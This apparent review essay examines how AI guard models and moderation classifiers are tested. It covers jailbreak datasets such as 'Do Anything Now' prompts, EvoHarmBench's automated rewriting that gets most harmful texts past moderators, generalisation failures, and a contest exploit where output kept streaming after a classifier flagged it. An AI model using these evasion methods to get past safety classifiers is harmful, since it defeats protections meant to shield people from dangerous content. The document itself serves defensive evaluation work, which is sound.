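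HarmBench and AdvBench requests are supposed to be blunt when they serve as starting material for disguised attacks. *WildTeaming at Scale* takes 159 HarmBench requests and adds the disguises itself, and *Behind the Mask* (2025) describes the AdvBench requests as fairly direct about their harmful intent. The bluntness is a problem when a tester runs a classifier on the plain requests and reports the result as its recall on attacks.

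Both researchers work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company that stands to gain if customers think the free datasets are poor, so their claims are worth checking. The duplication figures are easy to check because both datasets are public, but checking the claim about how attackers write requires evidence from real conversations.

### How blunt real requests are

The best evidence comes from *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which draws on a random sample of the opening messages that people sent to a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. Of the 10,166 messages in the final set, 7.10% were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreaks. The paper counts jailbreaks as a kind of toxic message, so about three-quarters of the toxic messages were not jailbreaks. This doesn't fit the claim that real attackers rarely ask plainly.

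At their recommended settings, OpenAI's moderation service caught only 11.7% of the toxic messages and Perspective caught 2.7%. Most of the toxic messages were therefore neither jailbreaks nor worded in a way that OpenAI's filter recognised. Lin and colleagues explain that people post opinions on social media but give chatbots questions and instructions, and a harmful instruction can sound friendly. On this evidence, many harmful requests are undisguised, as they are in AdvBench, but AdvBench's vocabulary may still be much more alarming than what people type.

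To save labour, the ToxicChat team first scored 7,599 messages with Perspective and labelled the 4,668 lowest-scoring ones non-toxic without reading them. In a trial, this shortcut would have missed one of 48 toxic messages. With so few examples, the true miss rate could be as high as 11%, and the missed messages would be the ones that sounded most innocent. Lin and colleagues therefore score classifiers only on the messages that people read. ToxicChat also labels toxicity and jailbreaking separately, so testers who reuse it have to decide whether to merge the labels. *CourtGuard* found that merging them into one safe or unsafe verdict causes disagreements, especially when the chatbot refused the jailbreak.

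WildChat is much larger, with about a million conversations from between April 2023 and May 2024. Zhao and colleagues collected them by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their conversations recorded and shared. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 6.05% of user turns and another detector, Detoxify, flagged 8.12%. At least one of them flagged 10.46%, but both flagged only 3.73%. Detectors like these would not flag so many turns unless blunt requests were fairly common. However, 88.51% of the turns that OpenAI's service flagged were sexual. People have little reason to disguise a request for erotic fiction, but may have more reason to disguise one for help with fraud. AdvBench is largely about crimes such as hacking and identity theft, and WildChat provides little evidence of how bluntly people ask for help with those.

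Like ToxicChat, *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) suggests that most harmful requests are undisguised. The researchers ran about 19,700 WildChat prompts through the open model Mistral and read all of the roughly 1,200 prompts that produced a toxic answer. Only 54 contained a jailbreak. They were looking for jailbreaks that work with any harmful request, so they may not have counted disguises written for a single request. Mistral also gave harmful answers fairly easily. Users of a stricter chatbot would have more reason to disguise their requests, so the share of undisguised requests probably depends on the service.

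Two other studies used WildChat together with LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large public log, and seem to disagree about how elaborate real attacks are. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, combined the two logs with four smaller collections, totalling 2.2 million conversations. They compared jailbreaks with ordinary conversations on 12 measures, including length, variety of vocabulary and predictability. Only 3 of their 36 comparisons showed more than a negligible difference, and they conclude that real jailbreaks are no more complex than normal chat. *WildTeaming at Scale* found an average of 6.26 disguises per attack in the two logs.

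The selection rules explain much of the disagreement. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a jailbreak if the user's text scored above 0.5 for toxicity. This rule counts a crude insult as a jailbreak and a politely disguised request for something dangerous as normal conversation. *WildTeaming at Scale* started from conversations that OpenAI's service had flagged, then kept only the prompts that drew a harmful answer from a model with light safety training, which excluded blunt requests that the model refused. Because one study selected for overt language and the other for attacks that worked, neither result is an estimate of how many real attacks are disguised.

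The share of messages flagged as harmful also varies between logs. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2.9% of user turns in *ShareChat* and 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, about half the rate in WildChat. All public logs probably under-represent the worst attacks, because someone planning a serious crime has good reason to avoid a service that publishes its conversations.

### Attacks shared on forums

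Some people publish jailbreaks for others to use. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources, including Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, over the year to December 2023. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mainly from users' tags. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), about 1.5 times the length of the other prompts.

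Piet and colleagues audited this collection to train and test jailbreak detectors. After removing duplicates, their data had 2,674 entries marked as jailbreaks, more than the 1,405 that Shen and colleagues report. Only 938 met their standard that a jailbreak should work with any harmful request. Many of the others were probably real attacks of a different kind. Piet and colleagues removed 1,036 role-play scenarios, often long stories meant to draw out explicit content. Sexual requests make up most of the flagged turns in WildChat, so removing these scenarios may have made the set less like real use.

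Of the 938 jailbreaks that remained, 866 had no harmful request attached. The person who posts a jailbreak supplies the disguise, and each user adds a request. Piet and colleagues added requests from other datasets. Many of their test items therefore pair a real disguise with a request that its users may never have made. Such a combination could be easier or harder to classify than a real attack, depending on how well the two parts fit.

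A forum also has no record of how often people use each jailbreak. Piet and colleagues estimated this from votes on JailbreakChat, a website where users rated jailbreaks. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks at random, some from those with many votes and others from those gaining votes quickly. This produced 3,000 test items from only 76 different jailbreaks.

Votes can be a poor guide to how often a jailbreak is used. In the WildChat log, 531 users tried "Do Anything Now" a total of 2,337 times, while 211 users tried another jailbreak 3,903 times. If every user had cast one vote for each jailbreak they tried, "Do Anything Now" would have received two and a half times as many votes as the other, although it was used 40% less often.

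### EvoHarmBench

EvoHarmBench, published in August 2026, avoids some of these problems because its starting texts are real attacks with their original content. Jian and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, collected 5,002 Chinese texts that had escaped moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms and that users later reported. Two moderation experts independently labelled each text, and a third checked the result. They noted the type of violation, the text's plain meaning and how the writer disguised it.

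The set contains only texts that the platforms' filters missed and a user reported, so it leaves out attacks that the filters blocked and successful ones that nobody reported. People are likely to report spam or abuse aimed at them, but two people who use coded language to arrange a bet have no reason to report each other. Jian and colleagues also used a language model to discard texts that showed no sign of disguise, and the experts skipped any undisguised texts that remained. The set therefore can't show what share of real evasions are disguised.

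This selection makes recall on the set very different from recall on all attacks. Suppose a platform's classifier blocks 900 of 1,000 attacks, and users report 30 of the 100 that get through. Its recall on all attacks is 90%, but its recall on a test set made from the 30 reported texts would be zero. A new classifier that caught 20 of the 30 would score far higher on that set, even if it missed half of the 900 attacks the old one blocked.

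The mix of attacks is artificial as well. Jian and colleagues took about 1,000 texts for each of five types of violation: advertising that lures users elsewhere, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam. They grouped texts with similar meanings and disguises into 47 distinct groups, then divided these into 229 clusters of at most 25 texts, so the number of clusters overstates the variety. Abusive content, for example, has three distinct groups but 42 clusters. The size limit stops a few common patterns from dominating the evaluation, which helps in finding weaknesses, but the clusters don't show each pattern's share of real traffic, which is needed for reweighting. The set also has no acceptable texts, so it can't be used to measure false positives.

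EvoHarmBench also tests whether a classifier can still catch harmful text after repeated rewriting. A language model rates how much of the harmful meaning each rewrite keeps, from 0 to 1. The score for a cluster of texts is the average rating of their rewrites, with any rewrite the classifier catches counted as 0. For the headline success rate, a rewrite counts as a success if it gets past the classifier and its rating is at least 0.5. Seven leading language models acting as moderators missed 38.4% of the original texts on average, and after 12 rounds of automated rewriting the success rate was 80.3%.

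Jian and colleagues call this rate a conservative lower bound, but their own check doesn't establish that. People reviewed 438 rewrites that had evaded a moderator and found harmful meaning in 228 of the 272 that the language model had accepted (84%) and in 128 of the 166 it had rejected (77%). The model therefore missed many real successes in this sample. But the team had deliberately started from equal numbers of accepted and rejected rewrites, and accepted ones are far more common in the main results, so wrongly accepted rewrites could outnumber missed successes there.

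If 84% of the accepted rewrites are real successes, the reported success rate of 80.3% falls to about 67%. The other 19.7% of rewrites either failed to evade the moderator or, in the model's judgement, lost their meaning. Even if all of them had evaded the moderator, and people found harmful meaning in 77% of them, that would add only about 15 percentage points. The success rate by human judgement is therefore probably between 67% and 83%, and the reported figure is near the top of that range.

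## How classifiers perform on unfamiliar datasets and real traffic

Few testers can compare their test items directly with real attacks, but many can run a classifier on data from a source that is new to it. Its score usually falls, sometimes by more than 50 percentage points. Possible causes include contamination of the first test, which researchers often suspect, and distribution shift. The score can also fall because the second test's definition of harm includes something the classifier was never built to detect, or because the two tests contain different shares of harmful items.

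### Withholding a whole dataset

A random split of pooled data puts texts from every source in both the training and test sets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared this usual split with a stricter one that withholds an entire dataset from training and tests on it. The pool contained 18 public datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious texts ranged from blunt harmful requests to instructions hidden in emails, and the benign ones included ordinary questions and old emails from the company Enron.

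Fomin ran each text through a language model, recorded the model's internal activity at the end of the user's message, and trained a simple statistical model to score the text from that record. Fomin measured performance by the AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen malicious text scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The AUC needs no threshold and doesn't depend on the share of malicious texts.

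With Llama 3.1 8B as the language model, the AUC fell from 0.996 under the usual arrangement to 0.912 when Fomin withheld each dataset in turn. The classifier therefore ranked the benign example above the malicious one in 8.8% of pairs, up from 0.4%. With three other language models, the AUC was at least 0.998 under the usual arrangement and between 0.829 and 0.920 when Fomin withheld each dataset.

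The usual test was so easy partly because many of the datasets have only one label. After Fomin merged the smallest dataset into a similar one, six of the remaining 17 were entirely malicious and five were entirely benign. These eleven supply 61% of the texts. A classifier that recognises an Enron email can label it correctly without having learned anything about attacks. By the published counts, a rule that scored each text only by the malicious share of its source dataset would have an AUC of about 0.97.

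A separate classifier could also identify a text's source, with 96.6% accuracy from a processed version of Llama's internal activity and 89.1% from the raw version behind the 0.912 result. This doesn't prove that the attack classifier relied on source information. Among the 50 processed features with the most weight, Fomin identified 14 whose weight depended on a particular dataset being in the training data. Removing all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the gap. Seven standard remedies for this kind of problem also failed to close the gap.

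A further check covered only datasets that contain both labels. For five of them, the gap between the two arrangements averaged 12.5 points, apparently in accuracy. Recognising which of these datasets a text came from doesn't reveal its label, so single-label datasets can't fully explain the gap. The classifier may also learn how attacks are worded in a particular dataset, or the criteria used there to label texts as malicious or benign.

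Adding a sixth dataset, BIPIA, raises the average gap to 41.1 points. If Fomin weighted the datasets by size, as elsewhere, the gap on BIPIA alone must be about 91 points. But the main classifier labelled 63.1% of BIPIA correctly when that dataset was withheld from training, so its gap there can't exceed 37 points. The check must have used a different classifier, perhaps one trained only on the mixed datasets. The result is still evidence that a gap exists without single-label sources, but it can't show how much of the original 8.4-point fall came from the classifier recognising those sources.

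Some of that fall may also be an artefact of the measure. The 0.912 comes from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers, whose best thresholds varied widely. A score of 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from another, which would put some pairs of texts in the wrong order even if each classifier ranked its own texts well.

In other ways, the stricter test was too lenient. AdvBench and HarmBench are similar, so withholding only one leaves similar requests in the training data. When Fomin withheld all the harmful-request datasets together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Something similar happened on a smaller scale when Akhi withheld whole attack types. Fomin also found that 10.5% of texts had exact duplicates in another dataset. All of these were benign, so some of the harmless texts treated as unfamiliar were already in the training data.

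### When the second test sets a different task

Fomin used the same pool of texts for both arrangements, whereas Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B labelled 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell less, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young considers Qwen3Guard's larger drop a possible sign of contamination and recommends judging guard models mainly by how well they generalise.

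About 62% of the public prompts are harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones (135 of 145). This difference greatly affects the accuracy of a model that rarely flags anything. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 21.8% of all the harmful prompts and correctly passed 97.3% of the harmless ones. If those rates were the same on both sets, its accuracy would be 51% on the public prompts and 27% on the new ones. Its actual scores were 51.1% and 24.8%, so the difference in class mix accounts for nearly all of its 26-point fall.

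The published figures give only a range for each model's recall, because Young doesn't report how many of the 10 harmless new prompts each model got right.

| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
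| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard caught far fewer of the new attacks, but Llama Guard's recall may not have fallen at all. Granite Guardian's recall fell only slightly, but it caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless ones. A small fall is a poor reason to choose a model, because random guessing would show no fall on average.

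These calculations assume that the public set has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. Young's source list adds up to 1,545 prompts, but the stated total is 1,445. The extra 100 are in the harmless column, and a later breakdown includes only 100 of the 200 prompts listed for JailbreakBench, so the study probably left out that benchmark's harmless half. The models' overall scores also fit the smaller total.

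Contamination could explain part of Qwen3Guard's lost recall, but the new prompts were also meant to be harder. Many of them give a business or research reason for the request. Across all the models, 87.3% of the business-style attacks passed as harmless, compared with about 45% of the public jailbreaks. Whether to block some of the new prompts also depends on a policy that a general guard model doesn't have. One is a plea to a shop to accept a late return. Another is a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, from a group of borderline prompts, most of which models were expected to refuse. A guard model built to stop violence or cybercrime is arguably right to allow both.

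Young reports strong agreement between annotators on the new labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89). This suggests that the annotators shared a standard, though the guard models' developers may have used a different one. Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination and that distribution shift or differences in prompt style could have caused the gap.

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) tested ProtectAI's prompt-injection classifier on 50 items written by a language model and reported an F1 of 1.000. On 200 items from JBB-Behaviors, part of JailbreakBench, the classifier's F1 was 0.000. The change of task between the two datasets explains the drop, though the paper describes it as evidence of memorisation and a complete failure to generalise.

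However, the first set contains prompt injections and jailbreaks, while the second contains plain harmful requests and harmless ones. Like LLM Guard and Prompt Guard in BELLS, the classifier detects attack techniques, which plain requests do not contain. In Fomin's tests on different kinds of attack, it caught every attempt to extract hidden information and 73.6% of jailbreaks, but none of the plain harmful requests. A score of zero on JBB-Behaviors is therefore to be expected, whether or not the classifier had memorised anything.

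The F1 of 0.000 also can't be the best score any threshold can give, which is how Neves and colleagues' table presents it, because flagging all 200 items, half of them harmful, would give 0.667. The zero probably comes from a fixed threshold. Their own system, GuardNet, also looks less impressive against that 0.667 baseline. Its F1 fell from 0.92 on the 50 items to 0.714 on JBB-Behaviors, where it wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless prompts.

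ProtectAI's classifier does miss many unfamiliar examples of the attacks it was built to detect. It caught only 8.0% of Fomin's indirect injections, which hide instructions in material such as emails, and missed most of the human-written injections in Akhi's public test. Those results are much better evidence of distribution shift than the fall to zero.

### A ranking that carries over and a threshold that does not

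A classifier can also still be able to tell attacks from harmless texts but miss most attacks because its threshold no longer fits. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, found this with CRA-Net, a small detector for conversations that gradually become harmful. It tracks, for example, how far the topic has drifted, how much sensitive information has come out and whether the chatbot is refusing less often.

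The team trained CRA-Net on synthetic conversations with eight user turns each and set its threshold to catch 90% of the attacks in a separate synthetic set. They then tested it on conversations with three user turns each. Of these, 750 were attacks from CoSafe, a dataset they describe as human-written, and 222 were harmless conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot logs.

CRA-Net's AUC was 0.919, so it ranked most attacks above most harmless conversations. But at the threshold from the synthetic data, it caught just 20.7% of the attacks, with a false-positive rate of 1.8%. Catching 90% would have required a lower threshold, which would have flagged 16.2% of the harmless conversations. The shorter conversations may partly explain the low detection rate, because a conversation's score is the highest it reaches at any turn, and three turns give it fewer chances to reach a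 high score.

Even the good ranking may be misleading, because all the attacks come from one source and all the harmless conversations from another. CRA-Net had trained on neither, so unlike Fomin's classifiers, it couldn't have learned to recognise them. But the two sources may still differ in ways that help it. For example, one of its inputs is the length of the chatbot's replies, which could vary between sources for reasons unrelated to harm.

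A simpler score in the same study, which combines three of CRA-Net's measurements, shows how different the sources are. Its AUC was 0.063, meaning it scored the harmless conversation above the attack in nearly every pair. Mishra and colleagues attribute a similar result on an overlapping set to harmless ShareGPT conversations wandering between topics more than the attacks do. Reversing the simpler score would give an AUC of 0.937, slightly better than CRA-Net's, so a classifier can exceed 0.9 on this test without detecting harm.

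Two existing guard models, neither trained on the synthetic conversations, performed very differently on the new dataset. Llama Guard 3 1B's AUC fell from 0.996 on the synthetic set to 0.695 on the new one, while a small version of Qwen3Guard scored 0.992 and 0.997. The paper also reports that Qwen3Guard has a false-positive rate of 100% when it catches 90% of the new attacks. That rate and the AUC of 0.997 can't both be right, because a model that could reach 90% recall only by flagging everything would have an AUC of at most 0.95. The 100% may come from an error in choosing the threshold.

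If the AUC is correct, Qwen3Guard performed very well on these attacks, although a larger version lost most of its recall on Young's new prompts. A classifier can therefore do well on one unfamiliar dataset and badly on another. CoSafe is also public, and Mishra and colleagues did not check whether Qwen3Guard had trained on it, so contamination could have raised the score.

### False alarms on different harmless texts

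Harmless texts vary as much as attacks do. Fomin's classifier, with its threshold fixed at 0.5, had these false-positive rates on five entirely benign datasets, each withheld from training:

| Withheld dataset | Contents | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Instructions for a chatbot | 0.4% |
| OpenOrca | Instructions for a chatbot | 2.0% |
| SoftAge | Prompt-writing examples | 4.9% |
| 10k Prompts | Varied prompts | 7.6% |
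| Enron | Company emails | 17.4% |

The rate on emails is more than 40 times the rate on Dolly's instructions. Under the mixture formula, a service whose traffic was half emails and half such instructions would have a rate of 8.9%, which a developer who didn't know the mix couldn't predict from any single benchmark figure. When Fomin included Enron in training, the classifier labelled 99.2% of the Enron test emails correctly. Training on a service's own harmless traffic can therefore make a classifier much more accurate on that traffic, and harmless traffic is much easier to collect than attacks.

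The false positive rate varied even more between datasets when Fomin instructed Llama to act as a security analyst and classify the texts. Llama caught 93% of indirect injections and wrongly flagged 18.9% of the harmless texts overall, but it flagged 40.6% of those from OpenOrca and 91.1% of the harmless emails in BIPIA. The error rate on emails would make it useless for screening them.

False alarms can also depend on tiny changes in the threshold. Mishra and colleagues trained a version of CRA-Net to ignore differences between attack families, using synthetic conversations from five families. At a threshold of 0.476, the detector caught 90% of the attacks in the synthetic validation set, but it flagged all 1,000 harmless ShareGPT conversations in a further test. At 0.492, it flagged none of them and still caught every attack in the synthetic test set.

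Mishra and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on harmless traffic in this way, which is sensible because a service usually has plenty of it. But their result is less reliable than it looks. All 1,000 harmless scores lie within a band 0.016 wide, so a slight change in the traffic could move many of them over the threshold. The team also chose the threshold using the same conversations on which they reported no false alarms. The perfect recall was measured on synthetic attacks, and the threshold for synthetic attacks had already failed on CoSafe.

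### Tests on production traffic

Production traffic consists of the texts a service actually receives, but it may contain too few harmful ones to measure recall. *Backprompting* (Cheng, Gentile and colleagues, 2025) tested a classifier on 5,000 samples from real use. The classifier looked for health advice in chatbots' answers, so the positive cases were not attacks. Only 8 samples contained health advice, while 350 were about health without giving advice and 4,642 were about something else.

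The team had trained the classifier partly on synthetic answers. To create these, they took existing texts, asked a language model what question each might answer, and then had it answer that question in its own words. One version was trained on a mix of these answers and public data. Another had a second stage of training on synthetic answers generated from examples of health advice.

Cheng and colleagues report accuracy and false-positive rates for the production samples but not recall. The number of missed cases can be calculated from those two figures. The table compares it with results on HeAL, a benchmark of 402 texts, 241 of which contain health advice. The false-positive rates on HeAL can be calculated from the published precision and recall.

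| Version | Recall, HeAL | False-positive rate, HeAL | Advice caught in production | False-positive rate, production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 72.2% | 19.3% | 5 of 8 | 0.70% |
| Two stages | 85.1% | 14.3% | 8 of 8 | 2.86% |

The one-stage version did worse on HeAL but was more accurate in production, at 99.24% against 97.14%. Cheng and colleagues call it their best setup on the real data and suggest that its more varied training made it more robust. Accuracy is a poor basis for that judgement, because a classifier that never flagged anything would score 99.84% on these samples. The one-stage version made fewer false alarms but missed three of the eight cases it should have flagged.

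Eight cases are also too few to compare the two versions' recall. The two-stage version caught all eight, but its true recall could still be as low as 69%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. The production test therefore mainly measures false alarms, and it is useful for that, although all the samples came from a single continuous period.

Both versions had far fewer false alarms in production than on HeAL, probably because 93% of the harmless production samples had nothing to do with health. The one-stage version's false-positive rate in production was 0.70%, or about 35 false alarms. If all of them were among the 350 harmless texts about health, its rate on those texts would be 10%, and its rate on a medical chatbot's traffic might be closer to that than to 0.70%.

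Anthropic measured the effect of its classifiers on a much busier service. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers trained on synthetic prompts and answers that a language model wrote from lists of permitted and forbidden content. One classifier checks the user's input and another checks the chatbot's output as it appears. The harmless training texts included material from contractors but none from production, so real traffic was a new source for the classifiers.

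A version of the classifiers designed to block information about chemical weapons raised the refusal rate on traffic to Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 additional refusals per million requests. Some of the refused requests may have been harmful, so this increase is not a measured false-positive rate. But most of the additional refusals were probably mistakes, because serious requests for help with chemical weapons should be rare. If one request in 10,000 were an attack and the classifiers caught 95% of attacks, they would wrongly refuse about 40 requests for each attack they stopped.

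The evidence on recall comes from other tests. In automated tests, the chatbot and classifiers together refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that Anthropic had kept out of training, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. Anthropic had previously invited 405 people to try to get an earlier prototype to answer ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

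This is a demanding test, because the attackers could change their methods in response to the classifiers. However, the human attacks were on the prototype, which refused far more ordinary requests than the later version, and the 0.38-point figure is for the later version. Stricter classifiers are easier to defend but refuse more ordinary requests, so Anthropic's two results don't establish that a single classifier was as resistant to attack as the prototype and refused as few ordinary requests as the later version.

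The contest also exposed a problem that a test of the classifier alone would have missed. The software around the classifier could keep sending text for a short time after the classifier had flagged it, so one participant seemed to have beaten the system.

### Separating contamination from distribution shift

To tell contamination from distribution shift, a tester needs a third test set in addition to the familiar and unfamiliar ones. The best choice is a fresh set made with the same instructions, sources and labelling policy as the public test. Its items are of the same kind as the public ones, but the classifier can't have trained on them.

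Suppose a classifier's recall is 91% on a public test, 85% on fresh items of the same kind and 35% on attacks from a new source. Contamination would probably explain the first 6-point fall, and the further 50-point fall would come from the change of source. Recall doesn't depend on the proportion of attacks in each test set, so differences in that proportion wouldn't affect the comparison. Relabelling the new attacks under the classifier's own policy would check that the task hasn't changed.

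The fresh set has to be fairly large. With 200 independent items in each set, the 6-point difference would have a margin of error of about 6 points, so it could be due to chance. With 1,000 in each, the margin would be just under 3 points.

None of the six studies has a fresh set like this. Mishra and colleagues come closest. They reworded their synthetic benchmark by having a language model write eight paraphrases of each template, keeping the labels, topics and conversation lengths the same. CRA-Net's AUC fell from 0.993 to 0.829, which they attribute to memorised templates. But they retrained the detector on the reworded conversations before testing it, so the result shows that more varied wording made the task harder for CRA-Net. It doesn't show that a detector trained on the old wording fails on the new. With the same change, the AUC of a version of CRA-Net without one of its training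 penalties rose from 0.881 to 0.931, which memorisation alone doesn't easily explain.

Accuracy on Mosscap fell from 99.5% to 79.4% when Fomin withheld the dataset from training. Contamination can still affect the higher score, because when a classifier is trained and tested on parts of the same dataset, the training set can contain close copies of test items. Such copies are likely in Mosscap, where every attack tries to extract the same password. Withholding the whole dataset limits this contamination, so some of the fall may come from losing the close copies and some from the attacks being of an unfamiliar kind.

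Fomin could separate these effects with a third arrangement that splits each dataset but keeps each group of similar texts on one side of the split, as *HaloGuard 1.0* does with its variants and translations. Even then, the public datasets may already have been in Llama's training data.

In Young's study, Qwen3Guard's recall was 53 to 62 points lower on new prompts than on public ones, which a changed class mix can't explain. The two sets differ in wording, difficulty and policy, and there are no new prompts similar to the public ones, so contamination could account for much of the fall or none of it.

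## How real attack records are anonymised and whether this protects people

A developer with real attack records doesn't have to guess what attackers write. But before sharing the records, the developer has to hide the identities of the people who wrote them and of the other people many of them describe. This can change how hard the texts are to classify.

### Who is at risk

An attack record can expose its sender, its target and third parties. The sender may mention a job or a town, or have a recognisable way of writing, and anyone who identifies them can tie them to an abusive message or an illegal request. The target is the person the text insults, threatens or asks about. Third parties appear when, for example, a user pastes in a colleague's email or a code file with its author's name at the top.

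Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, looked for personal details in WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT conversations. WildChat's creators had already run Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for removing identifiers, over the text. A second Microsoft tool, from Azure, still flagged something in over 70% of the queries. Many of the flags were for organisations, characters in stories or code that looked like a web address, so the share of queries that would identify someone is far below 70%. Some details were real, though, including a passport number and access keys for online services. Names also appeared in jailbreak attempts, and in many of these the user was trying to get somebody's phone number or address from the chatbot.

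WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations, but the people they wrote about did not. Publishing a record of harassment for research can therefore expose the victim again.

### Four ways to change a record

Suppose a forum bans insults aimed at named people, and a member posts, "Nobody at Tuesday chess wants D4isy Plum there, she smells." The member typed a 4 instead of an a so the forum's filter wouldn't recognise a name. The forum wants to use the message as a test item without identifying Daisy.

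Masking replaces each identifying detail with a label or a row of asterisks. Consistent replacement, also called pseudonymisation, swaps each detail for an invented one of the same kind and uses the same substitute whenever the original recurs. In paraphrasing, a person or a language model rewords the whole text. The most drastic method is to describe the message in general terms and have somebody who has not seen the original write a new item from the description.

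| Method | Possible result | The odd spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Nobody at [GROUP] wants [PERSON] there, she smells. | Lost |
| Consistent replacement | Nobody at Thursday judo wants Clara Finch there, she smells. | Lost, unless someone copies it |
| Replacement, then paraphrase | The club would rather Clara stayed away because of her hygiene. | Lost, along with the bluntness |
| New item from a description | R0wan is the worst goalkeeper we've had, and he stinks. | Kept, if the description mentions it |

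The odd spelling was the reason for testing this message, which is easier to classify without it. The mask also shows where the name is. Suppose 40 of 100 real insults disguise a name in this way. A classifier catches 12 of those 40 and 48 of the other 60, so its recall is 60%. If masking turns the 40 into plain insults with a labelled name, and the classifier catches 36 of them, its recall rises to 84%, although neither the classifier nor the attackers have changed.

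Masking software may also miss the name "D4isy", for the same reason the forum's filter did. It would then hide the ordinary names in a collection but leave the disguised ones, which a human reader could decipher.

Consistent replacement, which gives each person the same false name throughout, can preserve tricks such as writing a digit in place of a letter, if whoever replaces the names notices the digit and turns D4isy Plum into Cl4ra Finch. It also preserves links between records. If ten messages insult the same person, the repeated name reveals a campaign that [PERSON] labels would hide. But anyone who works out who Clara is from one message has identified her in all ten.

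A new item has the weakest connection to Daisy, but it is no longer a real attack and keeps only what the describer noticed. If nobody realised that the 4 was deliberate, the description will leave it out.

The forum can measure this loss because it still has the originals. It can run the same classifier on the original and anonymised messages and publish the two recall figures, which reveal almost nothing about any single message. If recall were much higher on the anonymised messages, outsiders would know that the public items are easier to detect than the original attacks.

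### Differential privacy

None of these four methods comes with a limit on how much it reveals. Differential privacy provides one. Let M be a randomised procedure that turns a dataset into a release, such as a collection of newly generated texts. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible releases,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

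Including a given record makes any release at most e^ε times as likely as it would be without that record. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so the record makes hardly any difference. At ε = 1 it is 2.7, at ε = 3 it is 20, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000. If an outsider initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Daisy's message is in the data, a release with ε = 1 can raise that to at most 73%, and one with ε = 3 to at most 95%. Many methods for training language models satisfy a slightly weaker version, which adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side of the inequality.

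The limit applies to one record at a time. For a person who appears in ten records, ε is effectively ten times as large, so someone targeted repeatedly in a campaign has weaker protection.

A developer can train a language model on real attack records, adding random noise during training, and then have it generate new records. The noise hides details that appear in only a few of the originals. The new records can still include a way of disguising an attack that thousands of people use, but they will almost certainly leave out one that a single person invented last week, which may be the one the developer most wants to test.

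Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, tried this on WildChat with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. One of their measures, directly relevant to test sets, compares the mix of topics in the generated conversations with the mix in the real ones. A score of 1 means the mixes are identical, and 0 means the generated mix is as far from the real one as an equal split between all topics would be. The score was 0.63 without noise, 0.45 at ε = 1,024, 0.06 at ε = 64 and −0.46 at ε = 3. The text's coherence also fell, from 3.28 to 1.63 on a five-point scale. A newer generator would probably write better, so these figures may overstate how much quality would be lost today.

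At ε = 1,024 the formal guarantee is meaningless, since e^1,024 has 445 digits. Yet on a second dataset, of patient descriptions, that setting cut the share of the original information that researchers could recover from 48% to 10%. The drop probably came from the noise making the text vague, since the guarantee can't explain it and a model answering medical questions did slightly worse with the generated descriptions (42% correct) than with no description (44%).

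### A release procedure from computer security

Computer security teams face the same problem with records of break-ins, and two datasets from 2026 show a careful way of handling it. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) released anonymised records of 200 real incidents from a financial organisation's security centre. The centre's staff first cleaned the records inside their own systems, and the originals never left the organisation. The research team then processed the cleaned records with different software. They searched automatically for personal details, checked for terms on a forbidden list and read the results. The two reviews replaced email and internet addresses, phone numbers, computer names and user identifiers.

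*From Production SIEM to Reusable Cybersecurity Artifacts* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) adds a check for rare terms, because a command or account name that occurs only once may point to a single person or machine even if it contains no name. The procedure also tests whether the records are still useful, for instance by checking that events are in the right order and that each computer keeps the same substitute name throughout.

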